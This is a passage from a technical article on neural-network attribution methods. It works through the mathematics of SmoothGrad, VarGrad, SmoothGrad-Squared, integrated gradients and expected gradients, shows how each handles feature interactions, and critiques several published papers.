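The series sums to the damped slope, 0.14, although no single term in it looks like smoothing. Stopping after the first correction would give $-1$, which has the wrong sign. The leading terms therefore approximate the sum well only when the noise is small compared with the distance over which the slopes vary.

Seo and colleagues were right that higher derivatives enter the map. They also conjectured that these derivatives might make explanations sensible, because SmoothGrad and VarGrad maps of an Inception v3 network looked better than plain gradients. They did not test the conjecture, and noted that computing the series directly is intractable for a real network.

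Their comparison of methods misleadingly lists integrated gradients as free of higher derivatives. Any average of gradients taken at points away from the input contains higher derivatives when expanded around the input. For integrated gradients, these include pairwise derivatives, because the points on the path all lie on one side of the input and their displacements do not cancel.

### What replaces the series in a ReLU network

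The theorem assumes derivatives that ReLU networks do not have. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and appeal to results showing that neural networks can approximate smooth functions. But their argument needs the converse, a smooth function that approximates the network. Such functions exist, but using one does not make the series valid.

Take the thresholded sum $\max(0, x_1+x_2-1)$ at $(0.4, 0.4)$, and replace its ReLU with a sharp softplus curve, $\frac{1}{100}\ln(1+e^{100z})$. The two functions never differ by more than 0.007. At this input the softplus version has a gradient below 0.00001, and at $\sigma = 0.5$ the first correction is below 0.00001 too. Yet the SmoothGrad score is about 0.39. Practically all of it is in the remainder, whose bound is useless here because it depends on the largest derivative anywhere in the ball, and near the threshold the derivatives are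 enormous. (Seo and colleagues explain class probabilities rather than raw scores. The series does register the higher derivatives of the probabilities, but it still misses the kinks in the network.)

For ReLU networks, the exact formula is simpler than a series. The network is linear in each region $r$ of the input space, with a constant gradient $\nabla f_r$, so

$$\mathrm{SG}(x) = \sum_r P(x+\varepsilon \in r)\,\nabla f_r.$$

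SmoothGrad averages the gradients of the regions, weighting each by the chance that a noisy copy of the input lands in that region. The thresholded sum has two regions, with gradient $(1, 1)$ above the threshold and $(0, 0)$ below it. At $\sigma = 0.5$, 39% of the copies land above the threshold, so each feature scores 0.39.

This formula also shows which scores a boundary can change. Because the network is continuous, the linear functions on the two sides of a boundary agree along it, so they differ by a multiple of the boundary's equation. Crossing $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ therefore changes the slopes in $x_1$ and $x_2$ by equal amounts and doesn't change any other slope. Crossing $x_1 = 0.5$ changes only the slope in $x_1$.

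The derivative rule returns if one starts from a network that some noise has already blurred. For any $\sigma > 0$, the rate at which the SmoothGrad score changes as $\sigma^2$ grows is exactly

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \partial_i\partial_j\partial_j f_\sigma,$$

where $f_\sigma$ is the blurred network. Adding noise again brings in the feature's own third derivative and the terms that differentiate twice with respect to a partner, but never $\partial_i\partial_j f_\sigma$. In the thresholded sum, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same role, so these two kinds of term are equal. Half of the rise in $x_1$'s score from 0 to 0.39 comes from its own curvature and half from terms shared with $x_2$.

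### VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared

Averaging discards the pairwise derivative because the noise pushes the slope up and down equally often. VarGrad should retain it, because it measures how much each feature's slope varies over the noisy copies, using the variance. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced VarGrad as a variance analogue of SmoothGrad but did not analyse what it measures.

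To leading order, the slope in feature $i$ varies around its value at the input by $\sum_j \partial_i\partial_j f\,\varepsilon_j$. The noise entries are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, so

$$\mathrm{VarGrad}_i \approx \sigma^2 \sum_j (\partial_i\partial_j f)^2.$$

The sum runs over feature $i$'s row of the Hessian. VarGrad therefore does register pairwise interactions, but much of the information about them is lost:

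- Squaring removes the sign. The functions $x_1x_2$ and $-x_1x_2$ get the same VarGrad scores, although raising both features together has opposite effects in the two.
- The sum does not identify the partner. Both $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ and $x_1x_3 + x_2x_4$ give all four features a score of $\sigma^2$.
- The row includes $j = i$, the feature's own curvature, so $x_1^2/2$ also gets a score of $\sigma^2$ without any interaction.

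Squaring also exaggerates contrasts. If one feature's Hessian row is a tenth the size of another's, it gets a hundredth of the other's score. This may partly explain why Seo and colleagues' VarGrad maps looked so sparse.

SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared slopes. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as an unpublished variant that was nevertheless the default in the open-source SmoothGrad code. Someone who ran that code without changing the settings would have produced squared maps and might well have called them SmoothGrad. The average of a squared quantity equals its variance plus the square of its average, so

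$$\text{SmoothGrad-Squared}_i = \mathrm{VarGrad}_i + (\mathrm{SG}_i)^2.$$

SmoothGrad-Squared adds the squared average gradient to VarGrad, which makes interactions harder to isolate. If a feature's gradients average to zero, the two methods give it the same score. Hooker and colleagues found that average gradients were very small for many of their images, and suggested that this is why the two methods gave similar maps and did similarly well in their retraining tests.

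*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) uses the name SmoothGrad-Squared for the square of the averaged gradient instead of the average of the squared gradients. The square of the average does not include the gradient's variance, and it ranks features in the same order as the absolute value of SmoothGrad. Results for one version are therefore not evidence about the other. For the thresholded sum at $\sigma = 0.5$, the average of the squares is 0.39 and the square of the average is 0.15.

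Mehrpanah and colleagues recommend squared gradients over signed ones, partly because squares cannot cancel. At $(0, 0)$, the product $x_1x_2$ gets SmoothGrad scores of zero but SmoothGrad-Squared scores of $\sigma^2$ for each feature, so the squared scores show that the features have some effect nearby. However, their formula for the average squared gradient cannot be exact, because it depends on the noise only through a power spectrum, which stays the same when the noise is centered on a different input, even though the SmoothGrad-Squared scores can change. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the scores for the product are 0.25 each at $(0, 0)$, but 9.25 and 4.25 at $(2, 3)$.

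### Is VarGrad independent of the gradient?

Seo and colleagues also derived a series for VarGrad and concluded that VarGrad is independent of the gradient. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) repeats this claim, which holds in a narrow sense. Adding $5x_1$ to a model raises the slope in $x_1$ by 5 at every noisy copy of the input, so the variance doesn't change.

Seo and colleagues go further and state that VarGrad is not related to the gradient map, but a single ReLU unit is a counterexample. Let the unit compute $\max(0, w \cdot x + b)$ and be on for a fraction $p$ of the noisy copies. The slope in feature $i$ is $w_i$ when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so SmoothGrad gives $w_i p$ and VarGrad gives $w_i^2\,p(1-p)$. Since $p(1-p)$ is the same for every feature, VarGrad ranks the features by $|w_i|$, as the absolute gradient does wherever the unit is on.

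The published series also adds up the variances of the individual Taylor terms but omits the covariances between them, such as that between $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^3$. For $f(x) = x^2/2 + x^4/4$ at $x = 0$, the slope at a noisy copy is $\varepsilon + \varepsilon^3$, and its variance is $\sigma^2 + 6\sigma^4 + 15\sigma^6$. The published formula gives $\sigma^2 + 15\sigma^6$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the formula gives 0.48, while the true value is 0.86. The omission does not affect the leading term or the narrow claim that the gradient itself does not enter.

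In a ReLU network, all the higher derivatives at a typical input are zero, but VarGrad is not. It is the variance of the slope across the regions in which the noisy copies land. A version of the leading term still applies if the Hessian is that of the blurred network. The linear fit from the previous section works for slopes as well as for outputs. If one fits a linear function of the noise to the slope in feature $i$, its coefficients are the blurred network's second derivatives $\partial_i\partial_j f_\sigma$, by a result that Torop and colleagues prove for ReLU networks. The fit cannot account for more than the total variance, so

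$$\mathrm{VarGrad}_i \ge \sigma^2 \sum_j (\partial_i\partial_j f_\sigma)^2.$$

For the thresholded sum at $(0.4, 0.4)$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, the right-hand side is about 0.15 and VarGrad is about 0.24. The feature's own curvature and its interaction with the partner each contribute half of the 0.15.

### Functions with the same maps

The table below gives the scores of five functions at $\sigma = 0.5$ in the limit of many samples, the first two at $(2, 3)$ and the other three at $(0.4, 0.4)$. Only the product and the thresholded sum contain an interaction.

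| Function | Gradient | SmoothGrad | VarGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂ | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | (0.25, 0.25) | (9.25, 4.25) |
| ½x₁² + ½x₂² + x₁ − x₂ + ½ | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | (0.25, 0.25) | (9.25, 4.25) |
| max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | (0, 0) | (0.39, 0.39) | (0.24, 0.24) | (0.39, 0.39) |
| max(0, x₁ − 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0.42, 0) | (0.24, 0) | (0.42, 0) |
| max(0, x₁ − 0.541) + max(0, x₂ − 0.541) | (0, 0) | (0.39, 0.39) | (0.24, 0.24) | (0.39, 0.39) |

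For the product, the slopes at a noisy copy are $3 + \varepsilon_2$ and $2 + \varepsilon_1$. SmoothGrad returns their averages, 3 and 2, and VarGrad returns their variances, both $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The mean squared slopes are the squared averages plus this variance, 9.25 and 4.25. The interaction therefore affects the VarGrad map, while SmoothGrad adds nothing about it to what the gradient already contained.

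SmoothGrad also responds to the thresholded sum, where the gradient is zero but the scores rise to 0.39. This rise alone doesn't establish that there is an AND-like interaction, because the single-feature unit $\max(0, x_1 - 0.5)$ behaves the same way. That unit switches on when the noise in $x_1$ exceeds 0.1, which happens for 42% of copies, so its score rises from 0 to 0.42. A difference between the gradient and SmoothGrad therefore shows that the slopes vary around the input, but not why they vary.

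A rise in two scores at once is no better evidence of an interaction, as the last row of the table shows. The function in that row is the sum of two separate units with no interaction between them, yet its scores equal those of the thresholded sum in all four columns. Computing the maps at many noise levels would not distinguish the two functions at this input. The thresholded sum is active when $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 > 0.2$, and each separate unit is active when its own noise entry exceeds $0.2/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.141. The sum of two noise entries has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single entry, so the two conditions are equally likely for every $\sigma$.

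The second row does the same to the product. Its function adds a part in $x_1$ to a part in $x_2$, so its joint effect is zero with any baseline. At $(2, 3)$ its output is 6, like that of the product, and its slopes at a noisy copy are $3 + \varepsilon_1$ and $2 + \varepsilon_2$. Each feature's slope has the same distribution as in the product, so any statistic that treats the features one at a time must give the same result for both functions. The difference is that the slope in $x_1$ depends on the noise in $x_2$ for the product, but on the noise in $x_1$ for the sum. The finished maps don't contain this information, but someone who kept the noise vectors along with the gradients could detect it. The SmoothHess method of Torop and colleagues estimates pairwise interactions this way.

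### How much of the variation the linear fit misses

The quality of the linear fit behind SmoothGrad's scores gives another way to see how much of the model's behaviour they leave out. For the product at $(2, 3)$, the output is $6 + 3\varepsilon_1 + 2\varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$. The linear part has variance $(3^2 + 2^2)\sigma^2 = 13\sigma^2$, and the interaction has variance $\sigma^4$. The two parts are uncorrelated, so the fit misses a share of

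$$\frac{\sigma^4}{13\sigma^2 + \sigma^4} = \frac{\sigma^2}{13 + \sigma^2}.$$

This is about 2% at $\sigma = 0.5$ and about 24% at $\sigma = 2$, although the scores are $(3, 2)$ in both cases. For the thresholded sum at $(0.4, 0.4)$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, the fit misses about 36%.

VarGrad puts a ceiling on the missed variance. A standard result for Gaussian noise, the Poincaré inequality, states that the variance of a function's output is at most $\sigma^2$ times the average squared length of its gradient. Subtracting the linear fit from the model leaves a function whose slopes are the deviations of the original slopes from their averages. The average squares of those deviations are the VarGrad scores, so the missed variance is at most

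$$\sigma^2 \sum_i \mathrm{VarGrad}_i.$$

For the product at $\sigma = 0.5$, the ceiling is 0.125 and the missed variance is 0.0625. If all the VarGrad scores are close to zero, the model is nearly linear over the neighbourhood the noise covers, so there is little interaction to miss. Large scores are harder to interpret. The sum of separate parts in the second row of the table has no interaction, but its terms $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon_1^2$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon_2^2$ together also have variance $\sigma^4$. The linear fit therefore misses 2% at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 24% at $\sigma = 2$, the same as for the product.

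## How does expected gradients divide a joint effect among features?

SmoothGrad averages gradients at sampled copies on all sides of the input, so pairwise derivatives cancel out. Expected gradients instead takes gradients along lines from background examples to the input, and multiplies each gradient by the difference between the input and the background example. Its scores satisfy completeness, so they must include every joint effect that contributes to the output. How much of a joint effect each feature receives depends on the path and the background examples.

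### From one baseline to many

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, uses a single baseline $x'$. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, averages each partial derivative along the way, and multiplies the average by the feature's total change:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial_i f$ as $\alpha$ increases, and integrating this rate from $\alpha = 0$ to $1$ gives $f(x) - f(x')$. Each feature's score is the integral of its own term, so the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, which is the completeness property.

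The method therefore handles saturation. The function $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ has slope 0 at $x = 2$, but between 0 and 2 its slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is 1/2 and the change in $x$ is 2, so the score is 1, the full rise in the output.

A feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero. With a black baseline, black pixels get no credit even when they make up the object. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replaced the single baseline with a distribution $D$ of background examples, usually the training data. The expected gradients score is the average integrated gradients score over that distribution:

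$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\Big[(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial_i f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\Big].$$

Writing both averages as one expectation leads directly to a sampling algorithm:

1. Draw a background example $x'$ from the training data and a number $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, and multiply it, feature by feature, by $x - x'$.
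3. Repeat, and average the results.

Each draw requires one gradient. According to Erion and colleagues, the original advice for integrated gradients was to use 20 to 300 gradients per baseline, so 100 baselines would require at least 2,000. Expected gradients can sample 100 baselines with 100 gradients, though the estimate for each baseline is rough.

In the limit of many draws, the scores sum to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(x')]$, the output at the input minus the average output over the background. A single draw does not have this property. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with background $(0, 0)$, a draw with $\alpha = 0.9$ gives each feature 0.9, which sums to 1.8 instead of 1. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, suggest checking the gap between the sum of the scores and its limit, together with the standard errors of the scores. The standard errors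 are needed because errors in different features can cancel in the sum.

Mei and Lin point out two limits of expected gradients for banks that want to explain why one loss forecast differs from the previous one. First, the method explains a forecast's difference from an average output. To explain its difference from last year's forecast, a bank would have to use last year's inputs as the only background, which turns the method back into integrated gradients. Second, many credit models sort balances or loan attributes into bands, so their output can jump at the edges of the bands. Gradients miss these jumps, as they did for the step function under SmoothGrad, so completeness fails.

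Erion and colleagues list four other properties that expected gradients keeps from integrated gradients. Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. A feature that the model does not use scores zero. The scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the models' scores. Two features that play the same role in the model and have the same value are guaranteed the same score only if swapping them also leaves the background distribution unchanged, a condition that Erion and colleagues leave out. For example, the model $x_1 + x_2$ treats its features identically, yet at $(1, 1)$ their scores are 1 and 0 if their background averages are 0 and 1.

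### Shares in proportion to exponents

To see what happens to a joint effect, take one baseline and write $\Delta_i = x_i - x'_i$ for the change in feature $i$. A polynomial model, or the Taylor series of a smooth one, is a sum of terms of the form

$$T = c\,\Delta_1^{k_1}\Delta_2^{k_2}\cdots\Delta_d^{k_d}.$$

Partway along the line, every change is $\alpha\Delta_i$ instead of $\Delta_i$. Let $K = k_1 + \dots + k_d$. Differentiating the term with respect to feature $i$ brings down a factor $k_i$ and removes one power of the change in that feature. Multiplying by $\Delta_i$ puts the power back, so the contribution at $\alpha$ is $k_i\,T\,\alpha^{K-1}$. The average of $\alpha^{K-1}$ between 0 and 1 is $1/K$, and feature $i$ therefore receives

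$$\frac{k_i}{k_1 + \dots + k_d}\;T.$$

Deng and colleagues prove this rule for integrated gradients and extend the proof to expected gradients by averaging over baselines. Features outside the term have exponent 0 and receive nothing. A term with a single feature goes entirely to that feature. With baseline $(0, 0)$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each receive half of the product $x_1x_2$, while $x_1$ receives 2/3 of $x_1^2x_2$ and $x_2$ receives 1/3.

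The split depends on the exponents of the changes from the baseline, $\Delta_i$, so it can vary with the baseline even for the same function. At $(2, 1)$, the function $x_1^2x_2$ has a joint effect of 4 with baseline $(0, 0)$, and $x_1$ gets two thirds of it. With baseline $(1, 0)$, the joint effect is 3, made up of the terms $2\Delta_1\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_1^2\Delta_2$, and $x_1$ gets $1 + 2/3$, or about 56% of the total. Expected gradients averages these splits over many baselines.

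The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, divides joint effects differently. It switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, credits each feature with the change in output when it is switched, and averages these changes over all possible orders. For $x_1^2x_2$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, switching either feature first leaves the output at zero, and switching the other then produces the whole output. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so each gets half of the output. In general, the Shapley value divides a joint effect equally among the features involved, whatever their exponents.

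If we split each feature's change into many tiny steps and compute Shapley values with each step as a separate player, each feature's total approaches its integrated gradients value as the steps shrink, provided the model is smooth. This limit is called the Aumann–Shapley value.

Expected gradients is also called GradientSHAP, after SHAP, a framework and software package for explanations based on Shapley values. The name is a little misleading because, as Mei and Lin note, the scores generally differ from exact Shapley values. The two methods agree, for the same backgrounds, when the model is a sum of products in which no feature has an exponent above 1. In the study-room model, $3\,\text{book} + 2\,\text{desk}\cdot\text{lamp}\cdot\text{book}$, both split the joint effect of 2 equally among the three objects. With all three objects present and an empty room as the background, the book scores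 3.67 and the desk and lamp 0.67 each, for a total of 5. Gradient times input gave the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each.

### Which split is right?

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, compare the two rules on $x_1x_2^2 + x_1^3x_2 + x_1^2x_2x_3^2$ at $(10, 2, 1)$, where the output is 2,240. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ about 1,593 and $x_2$ about 567, while the Shapley value gives each of them about 1,087. They consider both splits reasonable. Integrated gradients suits features that are sums of money invested by partners, because the partner who invests more deserves the higher return. The Shapley value suits features that are neighbouring pixels, because there is no reason to reward the pixel with the higher value.

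The investment argument misreads the rule. Integrated gradients divides each product term in proportion to the features' exponents, not the amounts invested. Most of the output comes from the term $x_1^3x_2$, and $x_1$ gets three quarters of that term because its exponent is 3 and that of $x_2$ is 1. If the return were $x_1x_2$, the partners who invested 10 and 2 would get 10 each, and if it were $x_1x_2^3$, the smaller investor would get three quarters. A feature's exponent measures how sensitive the term is to that feature. For example, a 1% increase in $\Delta_1$ raises $\Delta_1^2\Delta_2$ by about 2%, while a 1% increase in $\Delta_2$ raises it by 1%.

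General principles do not settle how to divide a joint effect either. Deng and colleagues (2023) require that an independent effect go entirely to its own feature, that a joint effect go only to the features involved, and that those features' shares add up to the whole joint effect. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both meet these requirements, but so would any other division that adds up to the whole, such as 90% and 10%.

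A more practical difference is that the Shapley value uses only inputs in which each feature has either its actual or its baseline value, while integrated gradients uses the points in between. Suppose the study-room model contained $\text{desk}\cdot\text{lamp}\cdot\text{book}^2$ instead of $\text{desk}\cdot\text{lamp}\cdot\text{book}$. Since objects are either present (1) or absent (0), the two models agree on every real scene and have the same Shapley values. But for the squared version, integrated gradients gives the book half of the joint effect and the desk and lamp a quarter each, because the models differ at fractional values, such as half a book. A network trained on real scenes gets no such inputs in training, so its behaviour on them may be an accident of training.

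A ReLU network has no exponents to go by, but its scores follow directly from the path. A single unit that computes $\max(0, w \cdot x + b)$ has slope $w_i$ where it is on and 0 where it is off. Each feature's score is therefore $w_i\Delta_i$ times the fraction of the line on which the unit is on. For the thresholded sum $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$:

- At $(1, 1)$ the unit is on for half of the line, and each feature scores 1/2. The Shapley value agrees.
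- At $(1, 0.5)$ the output is 0.5 and the unit is on for the last third. The scores are 1/3 and 1/6, against Shapley values of 1/4 each.

The size of the change matters here, unlike in a product. The split can also be entirely one-sided. The unit $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ has output 1 at $(3, 2)$. The independent effect of $x_1$ is 3, that of $x_2$ is 0, and the joint effect is $-2$. The unit is active along the whole line, so the scores are 3 and $-2$. Feature 2 receives the entire joint effect, whereas the Shapley value would split it equally and give scores of 2 and $-1$.

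### Where the higher derivatives come in

Seo and colleagues list integrated gradients as free of higher derivatives, but expanding its score around the baseline shows which ones enter:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \Delta_i\,\partial_i f(x') + \frac{1}{2}\Delta_i^2\,\partial_i\partial_i f(x') + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \ne i}\Delta_i\Delta_j\,\partial_i\partial_j f(x') + \dots$$

The third term is half the sum of the second-order interactions between feature $i$ and the other features. For the product $x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, only this term is nonzero, so each feature's entire score comes from the mixed derivative.

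One can also expand around the input, as *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2020) does. (The paper explains the change from the input to the baseline, which reverses the sign of every score.) With $\Delta_i$ defined as before, the first-order term becomes $\Delta_i\,\partial_i f(x)$, and the second-order terms are subtracted. For the product at $(1, 1)$, each feature's score is the slope of 1 minus half the mixed derivative, or 1/2. With a zero baseline, the first-order term is gradient times input, which counts the joint effect twice, and the pairwise term removes the excess.

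Calling a method free of interactions means little unless the expansion point is stated, because the same score can be interpreted differently when expanded around the input than around the baseline. For example, occlusion replaces one feature with its baseline value and records the drop in output. The 2021 paper by Deng and colleagues expands around the input and classifies occlusion as a method without interactions. The 2023 paper expands around the baseline and concludes that occlusion gives every feature the full value of each joint effect it is part of. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, the score is 1 under both expansions.

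In the 2020 paper, Deng and colleagues tested how much of a real network's score the first- and second-order terms capture. They compared integrated gradients with its second-order version on models trained on MNIST digits, using smooth sigmoid units instead of ReLU in the networks. They divided the squared difference between the two sets of scores by the squared size of the original scores. This ratio was 0.12% for a quadratic model, where the theory is exact and only numerical error remains, 3.5% for a three-layer fully connected network and 40% for a three-layer convolutional network. Without the squaring, 40% corresponds to a difference of about 63%, so effects of third and higher order make up much of the score even in that small convolutional network.

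### The background changes the credit

For expected gradients, the scores also depend on how features vary together in the background. Consider $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, with background examples $(b_1, b_2)$ in which both features have mean 0 and their covariance is $c$. The slope in $x_1$ is the value of $x_2$, which rises from $b_2$ to 1 along the line and averages $(1 + b_2)/2$. The integrated gradients score of $x_1$ is therefore

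$$\frac{(1 - b_1)(1 + b_2)}{2} = \frac{1 - b_1 + b_2 - b_1b_2}{2}.$$

Averaging over the background removes $b_1$ and $b_2$ and turns $b_1b_2$ into $c$, so expected gradients gives $x_1$ an attribution of $(1 - c)/2$. The same calculation gives $x_2$ an equal attribution. They sum to $1 - c$, which is the output (1) minus the average background output ($c$), as completeness requires.

The model and the input are the same throughout, but the credit changes with the background. If both features have variance 1, the covariance equals the correlation:

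| Correlation in the background | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output over the background | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average independent effect, each feature | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Average joint effect | 0.2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Expected gradients score, each feature | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The middle rows come from switching features between each background example and the input, then averaging the results. A feature's score equals its independent effect plus half the joint effect. At a correlation of 0.8, the joint effect is the largest in the table but the scores are the smallest, because negative independent effects almost cancel it. At $-0.8$, the scores are high and come almost entirely from independent effects, although the model is a pure product. A reader who sees only the two scores can't tell how much of each comes from interaction.

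Shuffling each column of the background data separately would keep each feature's distribution but remove the correlation. The scores in the last column of the table would then rise from 0.1 to 0.5.

### Backgrounds close to the input

Erion and colleagues draw backgrounds from the training data. Deng and colleagues (2020) describe adding Gaussian noise to the input as a common alternative. With this background, $x' = x + \varepsilon$, expected gradients samples the same kind of neighbourhood as SmoothGrad but measures a different quantity.

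The change in feature $i$ from background to input is now $-\varepsilon_i$, and a random point on the line is $x + s\varepsilon$, with $s$ uniform between 0 and 1. The score is

$$\mathrm{EG}_i = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\varepsilon_i\,\partial_i f(x + s\varepsilon)\big].$$

In a linear model the slope is a constant, $\varepsilon_i$ averages to zero, and every feature scores zero however large its coefficient. In a curved model, the slope at the sampled point is $\partial_i f + s\sum_j \partial_i\partial_j f\,\varepsilon_j$ to leading order. After multiplication by $\varepsilon_i$, only the term with $j = i$ survives the averaging, because the noise entries are independent. Since $s$ averages 1/2,

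$$\mathrm{EG}_i \approx -\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\partial_i\partial_i f(x).$$

Only each feature's own curvature remains, with the sign reversed. For larger noise, and for ReLU networks, this is the curvature of the blurred model, averaged over noise levels between 0 and $\sigma$. Completeness still holds, but the scores sum to $f(x) - f_\sigma(x)$, the difference between the model and its blurred version at the input, so they explain only that difference.

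When the noise is independent across features, pairwise derivatives cancel in local expected gradients, as they do in SmoothGrad. The product $x_1x_2$ therefore gets scores of zero at every input and noise level. For $x_1x_2^2$ at $(2, 3)$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, the scores are 0 and $-0.5$, so the interaction affects the score of $x_2$, whereas in SmoothGrad it affects only the score of $x_1$. If the noise in $x_1$ and $x_2$ has covariance $c$, local expected gradients gives each feature in the product $x_1x_2$ a score of $-c/2$, while pairwise derivatives still cancel in SmoothGrad.

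Noise around the input treats all features evenly, so bright pixels have no advantage over dark ones, and the Taylor papers recommend it for this reason. But it also removes the first-order effects, which are often the main thing one wants to know.

Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, proposed a similar method, SmoothTaylor, as a bridge between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. SmoothTaylor draws noisy copies $z = x + \varepsilon$ and averages $(x_i - z_i)\,\partial_i f(z)$. It takes the gradient at the noisy copy, whereas expected gradients takes it at a random point on the line between $z$ and $x$. SmoothTaylor is therefore SmoothGrad with each gradient multiplied by $-\varepsilon_i$ before averaging. (Goh and colleagues omit the minus sign.) By Stein's lemma, the average converges to $-\sigma^2\,\partial_i\partial_i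 f_\sigma(x)$, which is again the feature's own curvature.

SmoothTaylor's scores do not always sum to the difference between the model and its blurred version. For $f(x) = x^2/2$, the score is $-\sigma^2$, while the difference is $-\sigma^2/2$. Goh and colleagues describe the method as loosely complete, but their derivation assumes that the noisy copies have nearly the same output as the input, in which case complete scores would sum to nearly zero.

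Yet Goh and colleagues found that SmoothTaylor gave sharper maps than integrated gradients on ImageNet photographs. When they tuned the noise level to each image, it also did better in their tests of sensitivity and noisiness. Part of what the maps show may be sampling error. In the linear model $3x_1 - x_2$ the true scores are zero, but with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 150 noisy copies, typical errors are 0.12 for $x_1$ and 0.04 for $x_2$, in proportion to the slopes. Goh and colleagues used 100 to 200 copies and displayed absolute values, which hide the random signs of such errors, so their maps could look informative even where the average being estimated is close to zero. Running the method twice with fresh noise and comparing the signs would test this.

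### Benchmarks and training penalties

The main evidence on expected gradients with training data as the background comes from Erion and colleagues. They compared the method with integrated gradients, plain gradients and random scores on 18 benchmarks, using synthetic data with correlated features. In each benchmark, they kept or removed the features a method ranked highest, replaced the missing values in one of three ways, and recorded how the model responded. Expected gradients outperformed integrated gradients on 17 of the 18 benchmarks.

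Most of the margins are small, such as 3.73 against 3.67 on the first benchmark, and the largest is about 7%. Erion and colleagues report $p = 7.2 \times 10^{-5}$, which is the chance of at least 17 heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin. But the benchmarks are variants of one test on the same kind of data, so they are not independent. They also fill in missing features with averages, resampled values or imputed values, which are all close to what expected gradients uses to represent absence. It is clearer that both methods did far better than plain gradients, which scored about as badly as random numbers on the signed benchmarks.

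Expected gradients was designed mainly to influence training. Erion and colleagues add a penalty on the scores, which they call an attribution prior, to the training objective. For images, the penalty is the sum of absolute differences between the scores of neighbouring pixels, which pushes the network towards smooth maps. Computing integrated gradients at every step would be very slow, but expected gradients is fast enough because it needs only one draw per training example, with another image from the same batch as the background. This adds one gradient computation per step, and the noise in the estimates averages out over many steps, much as it does in ordinary small-batch training.

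The noise from using one draw does not average out completely, because the penalty uses absolute values. If the difference between the scores of two neighbouring pixels is $+1$ in half of the draws and $-1$ in the other half, the true difference is 0, but the average one-draw penalty is 1. Training with one draw therefore also penalises variation between draws, which may contribute to its effect.

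On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the penalty lowered accuracy from 0.93 to 0.85, but at high levels of Gaussian noise in the test images, the network was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one. A penalty on plain gradients did not produce this improvement. The loss of accuracy reflects the strength of the penalty, which Erion and colleagues chose to give the smoothest maps within 10% of the original accuracy. When they allowed a loss of only 1%, robustness improved modestly. In either case, as with training on noisy images, the smoother maps come from a different network.

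The penalties did not always make predictions less accurate. When Erion and colleagues predicted how leukaemia cells respond to drugs, a penalty that encouraged similar scores for related genes reduced the error. Neither the same penalty on plain gradients nor a version with a randomised gene network improved the predictions significantly.

### A path that follows causes

The straight-line path changes all features in step, regardless of how they influence each other. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) modifies the path for cases where the causal relations between features are at least roughly known, as they often are for genes. The method fits a model that predicts each feature from its direct causes, then uses the chain rule to pass part of a feature's credit back to those causes. Averaging over backgrounds gives causal expected gradients.

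Suppose the model is $f = x_2$, and $x_2$ equals $0.8x_1$ plus a part that $x_1$ does not explain. At $(1, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, ordinary integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1. The causal version gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The scores still sum to 1, but $x_1$ gets most of the credit even though the model never uses it. Michiels and colleagues accept this because they want to find upstream causes in the data, and they advise against using the method to debug a model.

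On synthetic data with known causal effects, causal expected gradients, which uses many backgrounds, ranked features less accurately than causal integrated gradients, which uses one, when both used the same number of gradients. On a straight line, each feature changes at a constant rate, so one point per background gives an unbiased estimate. On the causal path, this rate varies and has to be estimated from neighbouring points, so each background needs several points.

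These experiments do not show how well the causal path divides joint effects between features. The synthetic test used a linear model, which has no joint effects to divide. The method's own model of the causal relations adds the separate influences of each cause, so it cannot represent two causes that act only in combination.

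## When do interactions have to be computed explicitly?

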